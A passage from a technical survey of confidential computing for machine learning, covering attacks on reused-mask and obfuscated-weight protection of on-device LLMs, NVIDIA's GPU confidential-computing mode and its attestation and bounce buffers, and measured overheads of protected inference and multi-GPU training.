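Larger protected memories would have reduced the paging and allowed larger virtual batches, but they would not have made DarKnight as fast as unprotected GPUs. For VGG-16, moving data took 26% of DarKnight's time when the enclave and GPUs ran one after the other. By these figures, the transfers alone took about nine times as long as the entire training step on unprotected GPUs. This estimate depends on the speed of the connection, which Hashemi and colleagues emulated at 40 gigabits per second.

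How much slower Goten is than an unprotected GPU is unknown, because Ng and colleagues give no times for one. At its measured speed, Goten takes 15 minutes for one pass through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. GOAT could come closest to the speed of an ordinary GPU if very few checks were enough, but it gives up secrecy.

### Attacks on reused masks

Later work on outsourcing has mostly dealt with inference and with the concerns of a different owner. A company that puts a language model on a customer's device wants to use the device's GPU without letting the customer copy the weights. Many systems obfuscate the weights, for example by shuffling them into a secret order, and keep the key in a TEE. The TEE also masks some activations so they do not reveal the order.

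Fresh masks are slow because the TEE has to compute the effect of each one, which is also what prevented Slalom from supporting training. Some systems instead prepare a small set of masks once, often ten, together with their effects, and combine them with random coefficients to make new ones. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, found that fresh masks were 37 to 55 times slower than this method across their tests. For Llama 3 8B with a 128-token prompt, the first token took 187 seconds with fresh masks and 3.6 seconds with precomputed ones.

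Saini and colleagues also show that the shortcut destroys the protection. Masks combined from ten vectors cover only a tiny part of a space with 14,336 dimensions, just as combinations of two arrows on a sheet of paper never leave the sheet. An attacker who collects enough masked values can identify that part and filter out the masks. In their simulations of such systems, recovering the secrets of one layer took about 6 minutes for Llama 3 8B and 101 minutes for a model with 405 billion weights. The stolen copy was as accurate as the original and ran 13 times as fast because it no longer needed the TEE. Preparing more masks slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

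The same weakness affects systems that test the GPU by mixing inputs with known outputs into its work. In Soter and TSQP, these test inputs are also combinations of a small fixed set. An attacker can learn to recognize them, return the correct outputs for them and falsify everything else.

*SpliTEE* (2026) avoids the flaw by preparing a bank of masks and using each one only once, as Slalom did. It also uses differential privacy, which adds random noise to limit what anyone can learn from the data. Single-use masks need a lot of storage. With Saini and colleagues' dimensions, one mask and its effect take about 74 KB per layer, or 2.4 MB per token for the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, even if the system masks only one matrix in each layer. A text of a thousand tokens would use up 2.4 GB of prepared data.

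### Attacks on obfuscated weights

The obfuscation has also proved fragile. *TEESlice* (2024) notes that shuffling is fast but leaves the values of the weights unchanged, so it protects them less than encryption does. To counter an attack called ArrowMatch, which exploited obfuscated weights, a system called ArrowCloak adds a shared secret vector to the weights before shuffling them. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) presents an attack that breaks ArrowCloak.

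*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) finds that regularly changing the secret key, though a natural defence, can make the weights easier to recover. Each new key gives the attacker another disguised version of the same weights to compare with the others.

*Amulet* (2025) gives a mathematical proof that its obfuscated model reveals nothing about the original weights. The TEE and the GPU exchange data only before and after the whole computation, instead of at every layer, and inference takes at most 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU. Like Slalom, *Amulet* starts from a trained model.

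These attacks do not directly break the training systems, because DarKnight draws new noise for each virtual batch and Goten uses new random numbers for every product. But the remaining slowdown is hard to remove, because the attacks defeat the obvious way to save time, which is to reuse random numbers. Research on training with older GPUs continues. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026), for example, concerns verifiable training with differential privacy. For hiding data and weights, however, a GPU with its own protection removes the need to disguise them.

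## GPUs with protection built in, and what inference on them costs

A GPU can safely work on unencrypted data if its hardware blocks the host from accessing that data. NVIDIA has offered this protection since the H100. Arithmetic on these GPUs runs at almost full speed, and programs can use nearly all of the GPU's memory. Most of the overhead comes from passing data and commands between the CPU and the GPU.

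### From Graviton to the H100

Graviton, a 2018 research design by Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, modified the part of the GPU that receives work from the driver, so that the host could not interfere with commands or read copied data. Because NVIDIA's chips are proprietary, the designers could test their changes only by emulation (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, 2025). HIX, from 2019, instead changed the connection between the processor and the GPU, but did not protect that connection or the GPU's memory against physical attacks.

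Only a manufacturer could make such changes to a commercial GPU. NVIDIA opened its confidential computing mode (CC mode) to early users in July 2023 and announced general access on the H100 in April 2024, according to its *Confidential Compute*.

### Setting up a protected GPU

CC mode works only with a confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists a processor with Intel TDX or AMD SEV as a requirement and recommends SEV-SNP. The host assigns the GPU to the virtual machine, and the GPU's driver runs inside it, whereas with SGX the driver runs in the untrusted operating system. Existing GPU programs run in CC mode without changes.

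Gu and colleagues pieced together how an H100 starts up by intercepting its communication with the driver and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents:

1. The GPU's small security processors start one after another, and each piece of firmware has to carry a valid NVIDIA signature.
2. The driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it. Of these, 32 belong to the copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move data in and out.
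3. A firewall blocks the host from most of the GPU's control registers and from the protected region, which covers most of the GPU's memory.
4. The virtual machine checks the GPU's attestation report. If it is valid, the user can set the GPU to accept work.

For attestation, every GPU has a private key that NVIDIA fused into the chip during manufacture. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, which it uses to sign the attestation report. The report holds 64 records, each with a hash of some firmware or setting. The verifier compares these hashes with reference values from NVIDIA and checks the chain of certificates that links the GPU's key to NVIDIA. It uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root certificate, so a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It also checks with NVIDIA whether any of the certificates have been revoked.

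A remote customer needs evidence about the virtual machine as well as the GPU, because an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine can read data before it reaches the GPU and control what the GPU runs. NVIDIA's attestation service can check the reports from both together. Attestation normally happens once, at start-up, so it does not slow down individual requests.

### Bounce buffers

The GPU cannot read the private memory of a confidential virtual machine, and the processor cannot read the GPU's protected region. Data therefore pass through a bounce buffer, a piece of unprotected memory that both can reach. To send a batch of inputs to the GPU:

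1. Software in the virtual machine encrypts the batch and writes the result to the bounce buffer.
2. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data over PCIe, the standard link between processors and GPUs.
3. The copy engine decrypts the data, checks that nobody has altered them, and writes them to the protected region.

Results return the same way in reverse. Both sides also keep a counter that increases with every message and use it in the encryption, so the check fails if the host resends an old message.

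Gu and colleagues could not observe this procedure directly for users' data, because the CUDA software that handles those copies is closed-source. Asad and Grunseid give some evidence of it in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). While a program copied 8.25 GiB from the GPU, they counted 17,505 calls to a decryption routine that handled 8.44 GiB in total. Both work for Confidential.ai, which, judging by its name, appears to have a commercial interest in the technology.

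Much else about CC mode is undocumented. An NVIDIA talk and NVIDIA's patents differ on which security processor produces the attestation report. When Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about 4.2 million addresses in the H100's control region, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values. NVIDIA has not documented all of these registers.

Gu and colleagues also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its messages to the GPU's control processor but leaves the message headers readable. The host can therefore follow some of the GPU's activity, and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop messages by changing the pointers in the queue. Transfer times also revealed whether a message was small or large. The team did not recover any user data this way and reported its findings to NVIDIA.

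### Why the GPU's memory needs no small enclave

Data-centre GPUs such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. This design leaves no socket where an attacker could insert a device, which is how the 2025 attacks on server memory worked. An attacker would have to open the package and probe its dense internal wiring, which Gu and colleagues consider difficult and likely to destroy the chip. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such attacks.

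This assumption makes the large protected memory possible. According to Chrapek and colleagues, the H100 does not encrypt its memory. The firewall keeps the host out, so the GPU needs no integrity tree or secure paging. A B200 has 183 GB of usable memory with or without CC mode, and Asad and Grunseid found that CC mode reserves only 0.7 GB of it for the driver. The rest is more than 1,900 times the usable memory of an early SGX enclave. A model that fits on the GPU without protection also fits with it, except in the rare case that it needs the last 0.7 GB.

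Sources disagree about whether newer GPUs encrypt their memory. Chrapek and colleagues state that the B100 generation added memory encryption, while Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, describe the memory of the later B300 as behind a firewall but not encrypted. Yin and Wang's measurements don't settle the question. They cite the GPU's nearly unchanged speed in CC mode as support, but fast encryption hardware might produce the same result, and memory access in their own test was 9% slower in that mode.

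The packaging argument also does not cover every protected GPU. The RTX PRO 6000 uses GDDR7 memory, which normally sits in separate chips on the circuit board, so the card's resistance to physical attacks must depend on something other than packaging.

### Which accelerators have this protection

In late 2026, NVIDIA offers CC mode on three generations of data-centre GPU, according to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*. NVIDIA (2025) and NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* list the supported configurations:

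| Generation | Products | Protected configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | H100, H200 | One GPU, or a whole eight-GPU server |
| Blackwell | B200, B300 | One GPU, or up to eight |
| Blackwell | RTX PRO 6000 | One GPU |
| Rubin | Vera Rubin NVL72 | A rack of 72 GPUs |

In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's accelerator TEE as the only one entering the market on a large scale. Researchers had also built a prototype TEE for Graphcore's accelerators.

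A newer standard, TDISP, would let a verified GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly, with encryption in the PCIe hardware and no bounce buffers. The processor, the GPU and the system software all have to support it. Linux added its first support for the link encryption in February 2026, and more is planned for later releases. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the support they needed was not yet shipping for their system. The measurements below therefore all include bounce buffers.

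### One inference step

Suppose a language model is writing answers for eight users and generates one token for each of them per step. In CC mode, a step goes as follows:

- The processor copies small inputs to the GPU, such as tables of positions. Asad and Grunseid found that a copy of up to 64 KB spends 3 to 6 microseconds (µs) on preparing the encryption, whatever its size.
- The processor submits operations, such as matrix products, over an encrypted command channel. One submission takes 15.7 µs instead of 3.45, about 12 µs more.
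- The GPU does the arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured 1,570 trillion operations per second on a B300 in CC mode and 1,574 trillion without it.
- The processor copies the eight new tokens back. Programs normally let such a copy run in the background, but in CC mode the call does not return until the copy has finished.

The weights and the key-value cache stay in GPU memory throughout, so they add nothing to the encrypted traffic.

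The number of submissions can matter more than the amount of data. vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, makes about 185 submissions per step in Asad and Grunseid's example. The extra time is

185 × 12 µs ≈ 2.2 milliseconds (ms).

CC mode reduced throughput by a third in a real run of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on one B200. Throughput fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second. With eight tokens per step, the time per step rose by 2.28 ms, from 4.51 to 6.79 ms. But encryption used only 0.5% of the processor's time in this test.

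Larger batches reduce the relative overhead because the GPU does more work per submission. A program can also reduce it by recording a sequence of operations as a CUDA graph and submitting the whole sequence at once. Asad and Grunseid tested this with an artificial program that ran 181 operations per step. CC mode lengthened each step from 2.64 to 6.36 ms when the program submitted the operations separately, but only from 2.50 to 2.59 ms when it submitted them as one graph.

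Each separate submission in that test took about 20 µs extra, so 12 µs is a low estimate. In a virtual machine with eight GPUs, a submission took about 31 µs.

### Is it the submissions or the copies?

Yin and Wang, who work for Phala, also profiled vLLM but found a different cause for the slowdown. They served a 27-billion-parameter model on a B300, handling 128 requests at a time, and throughput fell by 26% with protection on. Almost all the extra time came from small copies for which the program also allocated new memory. Each of these took 1,389 µs instead of 32 µs, while copies into existing memory took 31 µs instead of 25 µs.

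Changing how the program allocated memory or grouped its copies hardly helped, but turning off asynchronous scheduling did. With asynchronous scheduling, vLLM prepares the next step while it is still copying out the last step's results. This overlap saves time when CC mode is off, but in CC mode the copies have to wait for one another, so the program spends time arranging an overlap that never happens.

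| Scheduling | Without CC mode | With CC mode |
|---|---|---|
| Asynchronous (default) | 4,522 tokens per second | 3,550 tokens per second |
| Synchronous | 4,153 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

With synchronous scheduling, CC mode reduced throughput by only 1%. Compared with the fastest unprotected setting, the loss was 9%.

The two teams used different GPUs, models and batch sizes, so both explanations may be right for their own tests. Submissions matter most when steps are short. At 128 requests, a step took over 20 ms, so the processor may have had time to submit later operations while the GPU ran earlier ones. Yin and Wang's B300 results come mostly from single runs, but the differences between the default settings are much larger than normal variation.

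### Serving with and without patches

CC mode slowed SGLang, another popular serving program, even more with its default settings. When Asad and Grunseid ran Qwen3-8B on one B200 with an unmodified version of SGLang, CC mode reduced throughput by 34% with 16 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64. At 64 requests, the GPU spent more time waiting for the CPU, so it was busy 57% of the time instead of 74% and drew 543 watts instead of 687.

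The most important patch moves the copying of new tokens to a separate thread, so the main program can keep preparing the next step while that thread waits for each copy to finish. Another patch changes how the software picks the fastest version of each operation. The software normally times the candidates with a GPU timer, but CC mode restricts that timer to prevent timing attacks, so without the patch the software chooses from unreliable measurements.

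With the patches, a model with 72 billion weights lost less than 1% at up to 32 simultaneous requests. Across ten combinations of input and output length, the median loss was 1.2% and the largest 6.5%. Part of the improvement from losses of 34% to 39% may come from the larger model, whose steps take longer, so any fixed delay matters less. But Asad and Grunseid report that the copying patch alone cut the time per token on a single GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 ms, about the same as without CC mode, which suggests that most of the loss came from the software.

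They also served MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion weights, on eight GPUs. With inputs of 1,024 tokens and outputs of 2,048, the losses were 2.8% and 3.6% in two sets of repeated runs. With outputs of 256 tokens, the loss was 14%, mostly from encrypted traffic between the GPUs while the model processed the input.

### Measurements by others

The most independent results come from *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, for which Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla Anonym tested an H100 on Google's cloud. At a fixed request rate, protection reduced throughput by 15% for a model with 7 billion weights (from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second) and by 17.5% for one with 30 billion (from 994 to 820). The paper gives these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the lower, protected figure. Users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token.

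| Team | GPU | Software | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | not named | 15% and 17.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | SGLang, unmodified | 34% to 39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | SGLang, patched | typically about 1% |
| Yin and Wang | B300 | vLLM, default settings | 13% to 28% |
| NVIDIA | B300 | SGLang, patched | 1% to 7.5% |

NVIDIA tested a model with 397 billion weights, which is too large for one B300 even at one byte per weight. The company gives a headline figure of 98% of normal performance, but in its table for shorter inputs, four of the seven throughput losses exceed 5%.

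The very low performance losses were reported by companies with a commercial interest, and nobody outside the industry has confirmed them. But the teams agree that the GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down, and the patches address delays that two of the teams traced in detail. Until the patches become the default, an operator who installs standard software should expect to lose considerably more than 1%.

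Faster GPUs can make the relative performance loss from protection larger. Yin and Wang measured a loss of about 10% on an RTX PRO 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300 on similar workloads, because the B300 shortened the GPU's part of each step but not the copying delays.

### When data keep moving

Large encrypted transfers reach only about 10 GB per second. Asad and Grunseid attribute this to the encryption, which runs on a single processor core for each GPU. Yin and Wang measured 11 GB per second on a B300, compared with 55 without CC mode. On an RTX PRO 6000, they raised the total from about 5 to 35 GB per second by opening 24 separate CUDA contexts, each with its own connection to the GPU. Ordinary programs use one context, so they don't get this increase.

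This slow link matters little while a model stays on the GPU, but much more if a service keeps swapping models. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested this on an H100 with three language models of 16 to 27 GB (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). The GPU held one model at a time, while requests for all three arrived over 20 minutes.

Throughput was 45% to 70% higher without CC mode, so turning it on reduced throughput by 31% to 41%. The difference came from loading models, which took much longer in CC mode. Once a model was loaded, inference ran at the same speed. About 50% of requests with a 40-second limit finished in time with CC mode, compared with 70% without it.

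Better software can speed up loading too. In CC mode, Yin and Wang needed 287 seconds to load a 59 GiB model with vLLM's standard method, although the link could have transferred it in about six seconds. Their own loader, which opened several contexts in advance, took 8.4 seconds.

The same problem arises when a service moves parts of the key-value cache to the processor's memory to make room on the GPU. In Yin and Wang's test, bringing 1.1 GiB of cache back to the GPU for each request raised the wait for the first token from 405 to 935 ms. Synchronous scheduling reduced the wait to 413 ms.

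### Training on one GPU

The overhead of CC mode depends on what crosses the boundary between the processor and the GPU. With typical transfer speeds of 10 and 55 GB per second, a rough estimate for one GPU is:

extra time ≈ 12 µs × submissions + 0.08 seconds × gigabytes moved.

This estimate is too high when the GPU can keep computing while data is copied, and too low when small copies are badly scheduled. Arithmetic adds nothing to the estimate, so a training step that does a lot of work on data already in GPU memory should slow down only a little.

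Take the model with 8 billion weights from earlier sections, trained with Adam on a B200. Four texts of 2,048 tokens need about 164 GB if the software recomputes the attention scores, so everything fits. The arithmetic for these 8,192 tokens takes at least 0.2 seconds. CC mode adds the following:

- The input is only about 33 KB, so encrypting it takes a negligible amount of time.
- If the step involved 2,000 separate submissions, they would add 24 ms, or 12%. Much of this could overlap with the GPU's work, because training does not have to read back a token before it can continue. CUDA graphs could reduce it further.
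- Saving the 32-bit weights and optimizer state moves 96 GB and takes about 8 seconds longer. Once an hour, that is 0.2% of the time.

Image networks have larger inputs. A batch of 256 images for VGG-16 takes up 154 MB when stored as 4-byte numbers. Sending it at 10 GB per second takes 15 ms, while an H100 needs at least 24 ms for the step's arithmetic. Sending one byte per colour value reduces the transfer to 4 ms. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also identifies the encryption of input batches as the bottleneck when training on one protected GPU, but notes that these transfers are infrequent.

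*Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (2022) reports measurements of a single accelerator in Graphcore's prototype. Training ResNet-110 on small images for 64 passes through the data took 1,123 seconds with protection and 1,089 without, an overhead of 3%. Across three networks, one protected accelerator was 13 to 17 times as fast as a large server with AMD's SEV-SNP. The prototype was incomplete and used a different chip, so it supports the estimate for NVIDIA's GPUs only indirectly. Asad and Grunseid measured training only on eight GPUs, where traffic between the GPUs adds further overhead.

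Memory still matters if the training state does not fit on the GPU. An H100 has 80 GB, which is too little to train the same model with Adam. The software could keep the optimizer state in the CPU's memory, sending out 16 GB of gradients and bringing back 16 GB of updated weights at each step. These transfers would take 0.6 seconds on an unprotected machine, at 55 GB per second, but 3.2 seconds in CC mode. The arithmetic would take 0.4 seconds. If the transfers and arithmetic did not overlap, protection would make each step 3.6 times as long, not counting the optimizer's own work. LoRA would avoid most of these transfers.

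## Training across several protected GPUs

Several protected GPUs can train one model together only if they can exchange data without exposing it to the host. On eight B200s, which encrypt this traffic in hardware, protection made training steps 11% to 24% longer. In an earlier emulation that encrypted the traffic in software, training on four GPUs took up to 42 times as long. Nobody appears to have published measurements for training across several servers.

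Large models need many GPUs for both memory and speed. Training a model with 70 billion weights, for example, takes 1,120 GB of memory, which is more than six B200s have. A smaller model may fit on one GPU, but training it there could take a year.

### A ring all-reduce with encryption

In data parallelism, where every GPU has a full copy of the model, the GPUs usually sum their gradients with a ring all-reduce at every step. Suppose three GPUs have each computed gradients for a model with three weights. In each pass, every GPU sends one number to the next GPU, and the last one sends to the first. During the first two passes the receiver adds the incoming number to its own, and during the last two it overwrites its own:

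| | GPU 1 | GPU 2 | GPU 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After pass 1 | 1, 2, 12 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 13, 9 |
| After pass 2 | 1, 15, 12 | 5, 5, 18 | 12, 13, 9 |
| After pass 3 | 12, 15, 12 | 5, 15, 18 | 12, 13, 18 |
| After pass 4 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 | 12, 15, 18 |

If the links between the GPUs are not trusted, the sender must also encrypt its piece and compute a tag on each pass, and the receiver must decrypt the piece and check the tag. In the first half, the receiver needs the decrypted piece so that it can add its own values. In the second half, it only forwards the piece, but it still has to decrypt and re-encrypt it because each pair of GPUs has its own key.

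### Counting the cryptographic operations

A ring all-reduce over *n* GPUs takes 2(*n* − 1) passes. Each GPU performs two cryptographic operations per pass, one as sender and one as receiver, so it performs 4(*n* − 1) per all-reduce.

A training step usually involves many all-reduces. PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, collects gradients in buckets during the backward pass and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full. The exchange can then overlap with the rest of the backward pass. For *k* all-reduces per step, Lee and colleagues give the number of operations on each GPU as

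4 × *k* × (*n* − 1).

They counted the all-reduces for several models, which gives these totals:

| Model | All-reduces per step | Operations, 2 GPUs | Operations, 4 GPUs | Operations, 8 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| BERT-Large | 38 | 152 | 456 | 1,064 |
| GPT-2 XL | 142 | 568 | 1,704 | 3,976 |

The data each GPU sends grows much more slowly than the number of operations. Going from two GPUs to four triples the operations but increases the data by only half. The time that protection adds therefore depends heavily on whether encryption takes a fixed time per operation or per byte.

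### The emulated slowdowns

When Lee and colleagues did their study, NVIDIA had not released a driver for protected training on several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. The researchers emulated protected training by adding their own GPU programs to ordinary training, which encrypted and checked every message between the GPUs.

With protection on two GPUs, each training step took 1.97 times as long for ResNet-50 and 16.8 times as long for GPT-2 Large. On four GPUs, the slowdown was 3.3-fold for ResNet-50, 41.6-fold for GPT-2 XL, and 8.7-fold on average across six models. This average must be a geometric mean, because the two GPT-2 models, each slowed more than 40-fold, would alone raise the arithmetic mean to about 14. On eight GPUs, the average slowdown was 16-fold, and GPT-2 XL took 81.8 times as long.

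The GPT-2 result depends heavily on the batch size. The GPUs exchange the same amount of gradient data however many examples they process, so a larger batch means more computation per exchange. Each GPU processed 1,024 images per step when training the ResNets, but only one text per step when training GPT-2, because it did not have enough memory for more. This left very little computation to overlap with the communication.

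A real training run could get around this memory limit by processing 32 texts one at a time and summing their gradients before exchanging them. If the unprotected step then took 32 times as long, the same amount of encryption would slow it 2.3-fold instead of 41.6-fold.

### Fewer, larger transfers

PyTorch lets users change the size of the buckets. Lee and colleagues measured how this affected encryption for GPT-2 XL. The last column multiplies the number of transfers by the cost of each:

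| Bucket setting | Data per transfer | Transfers | Relative cost per transfer | Relative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

A transfer of 246 MB took only 24% longer than one of 44 MB, so most of the transfer time at the default setting did not depend on size. The 400 MB setting reduced total transfer time by 90%. At that setting, training GPT-2 XL with protection took 1.62 times as long as training without it on two GPUs, and about 3 times as long on four.

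Some of these figures are inconsistent. Lee and colleagues report that the new setting made protected training on four GPUs 7.31 times as fast. That would reduce a 41.6-fold slowdown to 5.7-fold, not 3-fold. Nine transfers of 430 MB total only 3.9 GB, but the gradients take about 6 GB, so at least one of those two numbers is probably wrong. Larger buckets clearly helped, but the size of the remaining slowdown is uncertain.

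Arranging the GPUs in a tree instead of a ring made training 1.81 times as long on average, because GPUs in the middle of the tree had to encrypt and decrypt data for several neighbours. Dividing the weights, gradients and optimizer state between two GPUs, as in the method of Rajbhandari and colleagues, required only five exchanges per step and kept the overhead for GPT-2 XL to 21%.

### What the emulation could not test

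Lee and colleagues checked their encryption programs against a real H100 in CC mode. Training times for the two ResNets came within 16% and 13% of the real ones, and those for BERT and GPT-2 differed by 1.3% on average. Because the check used a single GPU, it covered only traffic between the processor and the GPU, and could not measure how fast NVIDIA's hardware would encrypt traffic between GPUs, such as gradients.

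By a rough estimate from the published times, the emulated encryption ran at no more than 2.5 GB per second, far below the speed of the links between the GPUs. On two GPUs, protection lengthened a ResNet-50 step from about 200 to 394 milliseconds (ms). Encrypting the images on the processor took about 34 ms of the added time, which leaves 160 ms for 20 operations between the GPUs, or 8 ms each. ResNet-50 has about 100 MB of gradients in five buckets, so an operation handled at most 20 MB on average in those 8 ms.

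AES-GCM, the encryption method that NVIDIA also uses, is slow on a GPU partly because of how it computes authentication tags. The GPU can encrypt many blocks of data at once, but each step in computing a tag needs the result of the step before. Lee and colleagues split every message into up to 65,536 separate chains so that the GPU can work on them in parallel. Dedicated circuits can do the same work much faster than a program on the GPU's general-purpose cores.

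### How NVIDIA links protected GPUs

The emulation matches neither NVIDIA's Hopper nor its Blackwell GPUs. GPUs in one server exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's own fast connection, and Hopper GPUs such as the H100 do not encrypt this traffic. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Hopper's multi-GPU mode, Protected PCIe, which gives one confidential virtual machine all eight GPUs in a server and the switches connecting them. The virtual machine still encrypts the data it exchanges with the GPUs, and the GPUs' firewalls stay on.

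Protected PCIe mode avoids the overhead of encrypting gradients but offers less protection. In a thread on its developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, NVIDIA confirmed that somebody with physical access could read the traffic on the links. It added that equipment for decoding NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. That would make an attack harder but would not rule it out. Lee and colleagues rejected the mode because it requires all eight GPUs and because they wanted to trust only what is inside the processor and GPU packages.

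Chrapek and colleagues note that customers who do not trust the links can send the data through the host's processor. This is slow. In the earlier example of a model with 8 billion weights on eight GPUs, each GPU sends 28 GB per step. An encrypted connection to the processor carries 10 GB per second, so the transfer takes 2.8 seconds, while the arithmetic for a small batch takes a fraction of a second.

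Blackwell GPUs such as the B200 have encryption circuits in the links. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, NVIDIA says these circuits work at or near full link speed. Software support came later. NVIDIA's release notes for driver version 580 list protection for only one Blackwell GPU at a time, but a user in the forum thread later reported eight B200s working with version 590.

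### Eight B200s in one server

In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid published training times for a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They trained two in-house models with Megatron, NVIDIA's software for training large language models:

| Model | Number format | Without protection | With protection | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 41 billion weights | bf16 (16 bits) | 13.95 s per step | 15.8 s per step | 13% |
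| Dense, 41 billion weights | FP8 (8 bits) | 14.5 s per step | 18.0 s per step | 24% |
| Mixture of experts, about 43 billion weights | not stated | 2.16 s per step | 2.40 s per step | 11% |

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many sub-networks, so it does less arithmetic per token.

Asad and Grunseid put training overhead at 10% to 13%, which leaves out the 24% for FP8. In one place they limit the range to bf16, but their recommendations and final table apply it to eight-GPU training in general. The lower end seems to count the drop in work per second instead of the increase in step time, since a step that takes 11% longer means 10% less work per second.

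They do not report how many times they repeated the training runs, and outsiders cannot repeat them with the same models. Still, the protected and unprotected runs used the same machine, and the difference from the emulation is far too large to be noise.

### What the links lose

Asad and Grunseid also tested the links directly, on four B200s. Two of the losses they print are too low for the bandwidths in the same table:

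| Test | Without protection | With protection | Loss as printed | Loss recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading with the GPUs' copy engines | 9,170 GB/s | 8,070 GB/s | 12.0% | 12% |
| Reading with the GPUs' computing cores | 9,388 GB/s | 7,693 GB/s | 18.0% | 18% |
| All-reduce | 185 GB/s | 156 GB/s | 10% | 16% |
| All-to-all | 149 GB/s | 130 GB/s | 10% | 13% |

In an all-to-all, every GPU sends different data to every other GPU. Mixture-of-experts models use it to send tokens to the GPUs that hold the right sub-networks. Very small messages slowed from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds, a much greater slowdown than for large ones.

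The recomputed bandwidth losses help explain the training times. If bandwidth falls from 185 to 156 GB per second, an all-reduce takes 19% longer. An all-to-all takes 15% longer.

### Where the extra time comes from

Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole overhead to encrypted communication between the GPUs. For the dense model, they used tensor parallelism, which gives every GPU a slice of each layer's weights. The GPUs must add up their partial results before the next layer can begin. In the usual design, this takes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. The GPUs mostly have to wait for these all-reduces, whereas they can exchange gradients while the backward pass continues.

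The reported computing speed implies about 280,000 tokens per step. A model with 41 billion weights might have 48 layers with a width of 8,192, so each token would add 16 KB to each of 192 all-reduces. By this rough estimate, the all-reduces in one step would cover about 900 GB of activations, compared with 82 GB for the model's gradients in 16-bit numbers.

At the measured speeds, encryption would lengthen these all-reduces by 0.9 to 1.6 seconds in total, depending on how the test software counts bandwidth. The actual increase was 1.85 seconds. Slower links can therefore explain much, and possibly nearly all, of the overhead in bf16.

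Slower all-reduces cannot explain why the FP8 step took 24% longer. The all-reduces took 19% longer, so the step would have lengthened by only 19% even if the GPUs had done nothing else. Asad and Grunseid measured a longer unprotected step in FP8 than in bf16, which contradicts their suggestion that FP8 speeds up the arithmetic, so that communication takes a larger share of a shorter step.

Small messages and commands may be responsible. The FP8 method in the test sets the scale of the numbers from the largest values in earlier steps, which the GPUs usually have to compare with one another. Each comparison is a tiny message, the kind that encryption slows fourfold. FP8 also needs extra operations to convert numbers, and CC mode delays every operation the processor submits. CC mode also blocks a feature that lets the switches copy one GPU's data to several others, so software that relies on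 it has to use another method. Asad and Grunseid do not separate these effects, partly because CC mode turns off the tools that record what the GPU is doing.

FP8 had no advantage for this model, with or without protection, so following the advice to use bf16 loses nothing here. It would make training slower for a model that FP8 speeds up.

### Why the two studies differ

Hardware encryption accounts for most of the difference between a 42-fold slowdown and one of 11% to 24%. At 8 ms per operation, the 1,704 operations for GPT-2 XL take about 14 seconds per step. With the B200's encrypted links, an all-reduce of the same 6 GB of gradients would take about 40 ms, compared with 34 ms on unencrypted links. The fixed delay for each small message would add a little more. So even with one text per GPU, GPT-2 XL would probably slow down far less on real B200s than it did in the emulation.

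The workload matters too. A B200 step in Asad and Grunseid's test processed hundreds of thousands of tokens, while GPT-2 processed one text per GPU in the emulation, so fixed delays for each exchange made up a much smaller share of the B200 step.

Tensor parallelism, on the other hand, probably raised the overhead on the B200s, because it exchanges far more data than data parallelism and leaves less chance to overlap the exchange with computation. Asad and Grunseid's inference tests are consistent with this. As inputs grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, with output fixed at 256 tokens, the throughput loss rose from 9% to 14.5% in a model that used tensor parallelism and fell from 11% to 2% in another model that did not.

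A dense model trained with data parallelism, or with its training state divided among the GPUs, might therefore have less than 13% overhead on the same server. Nobody seems to have tested this on protected B200s. The emulation remains useful for hardware that has to encrypt in software, where sending fewer, larger messages would matter most.

### Beyond one server

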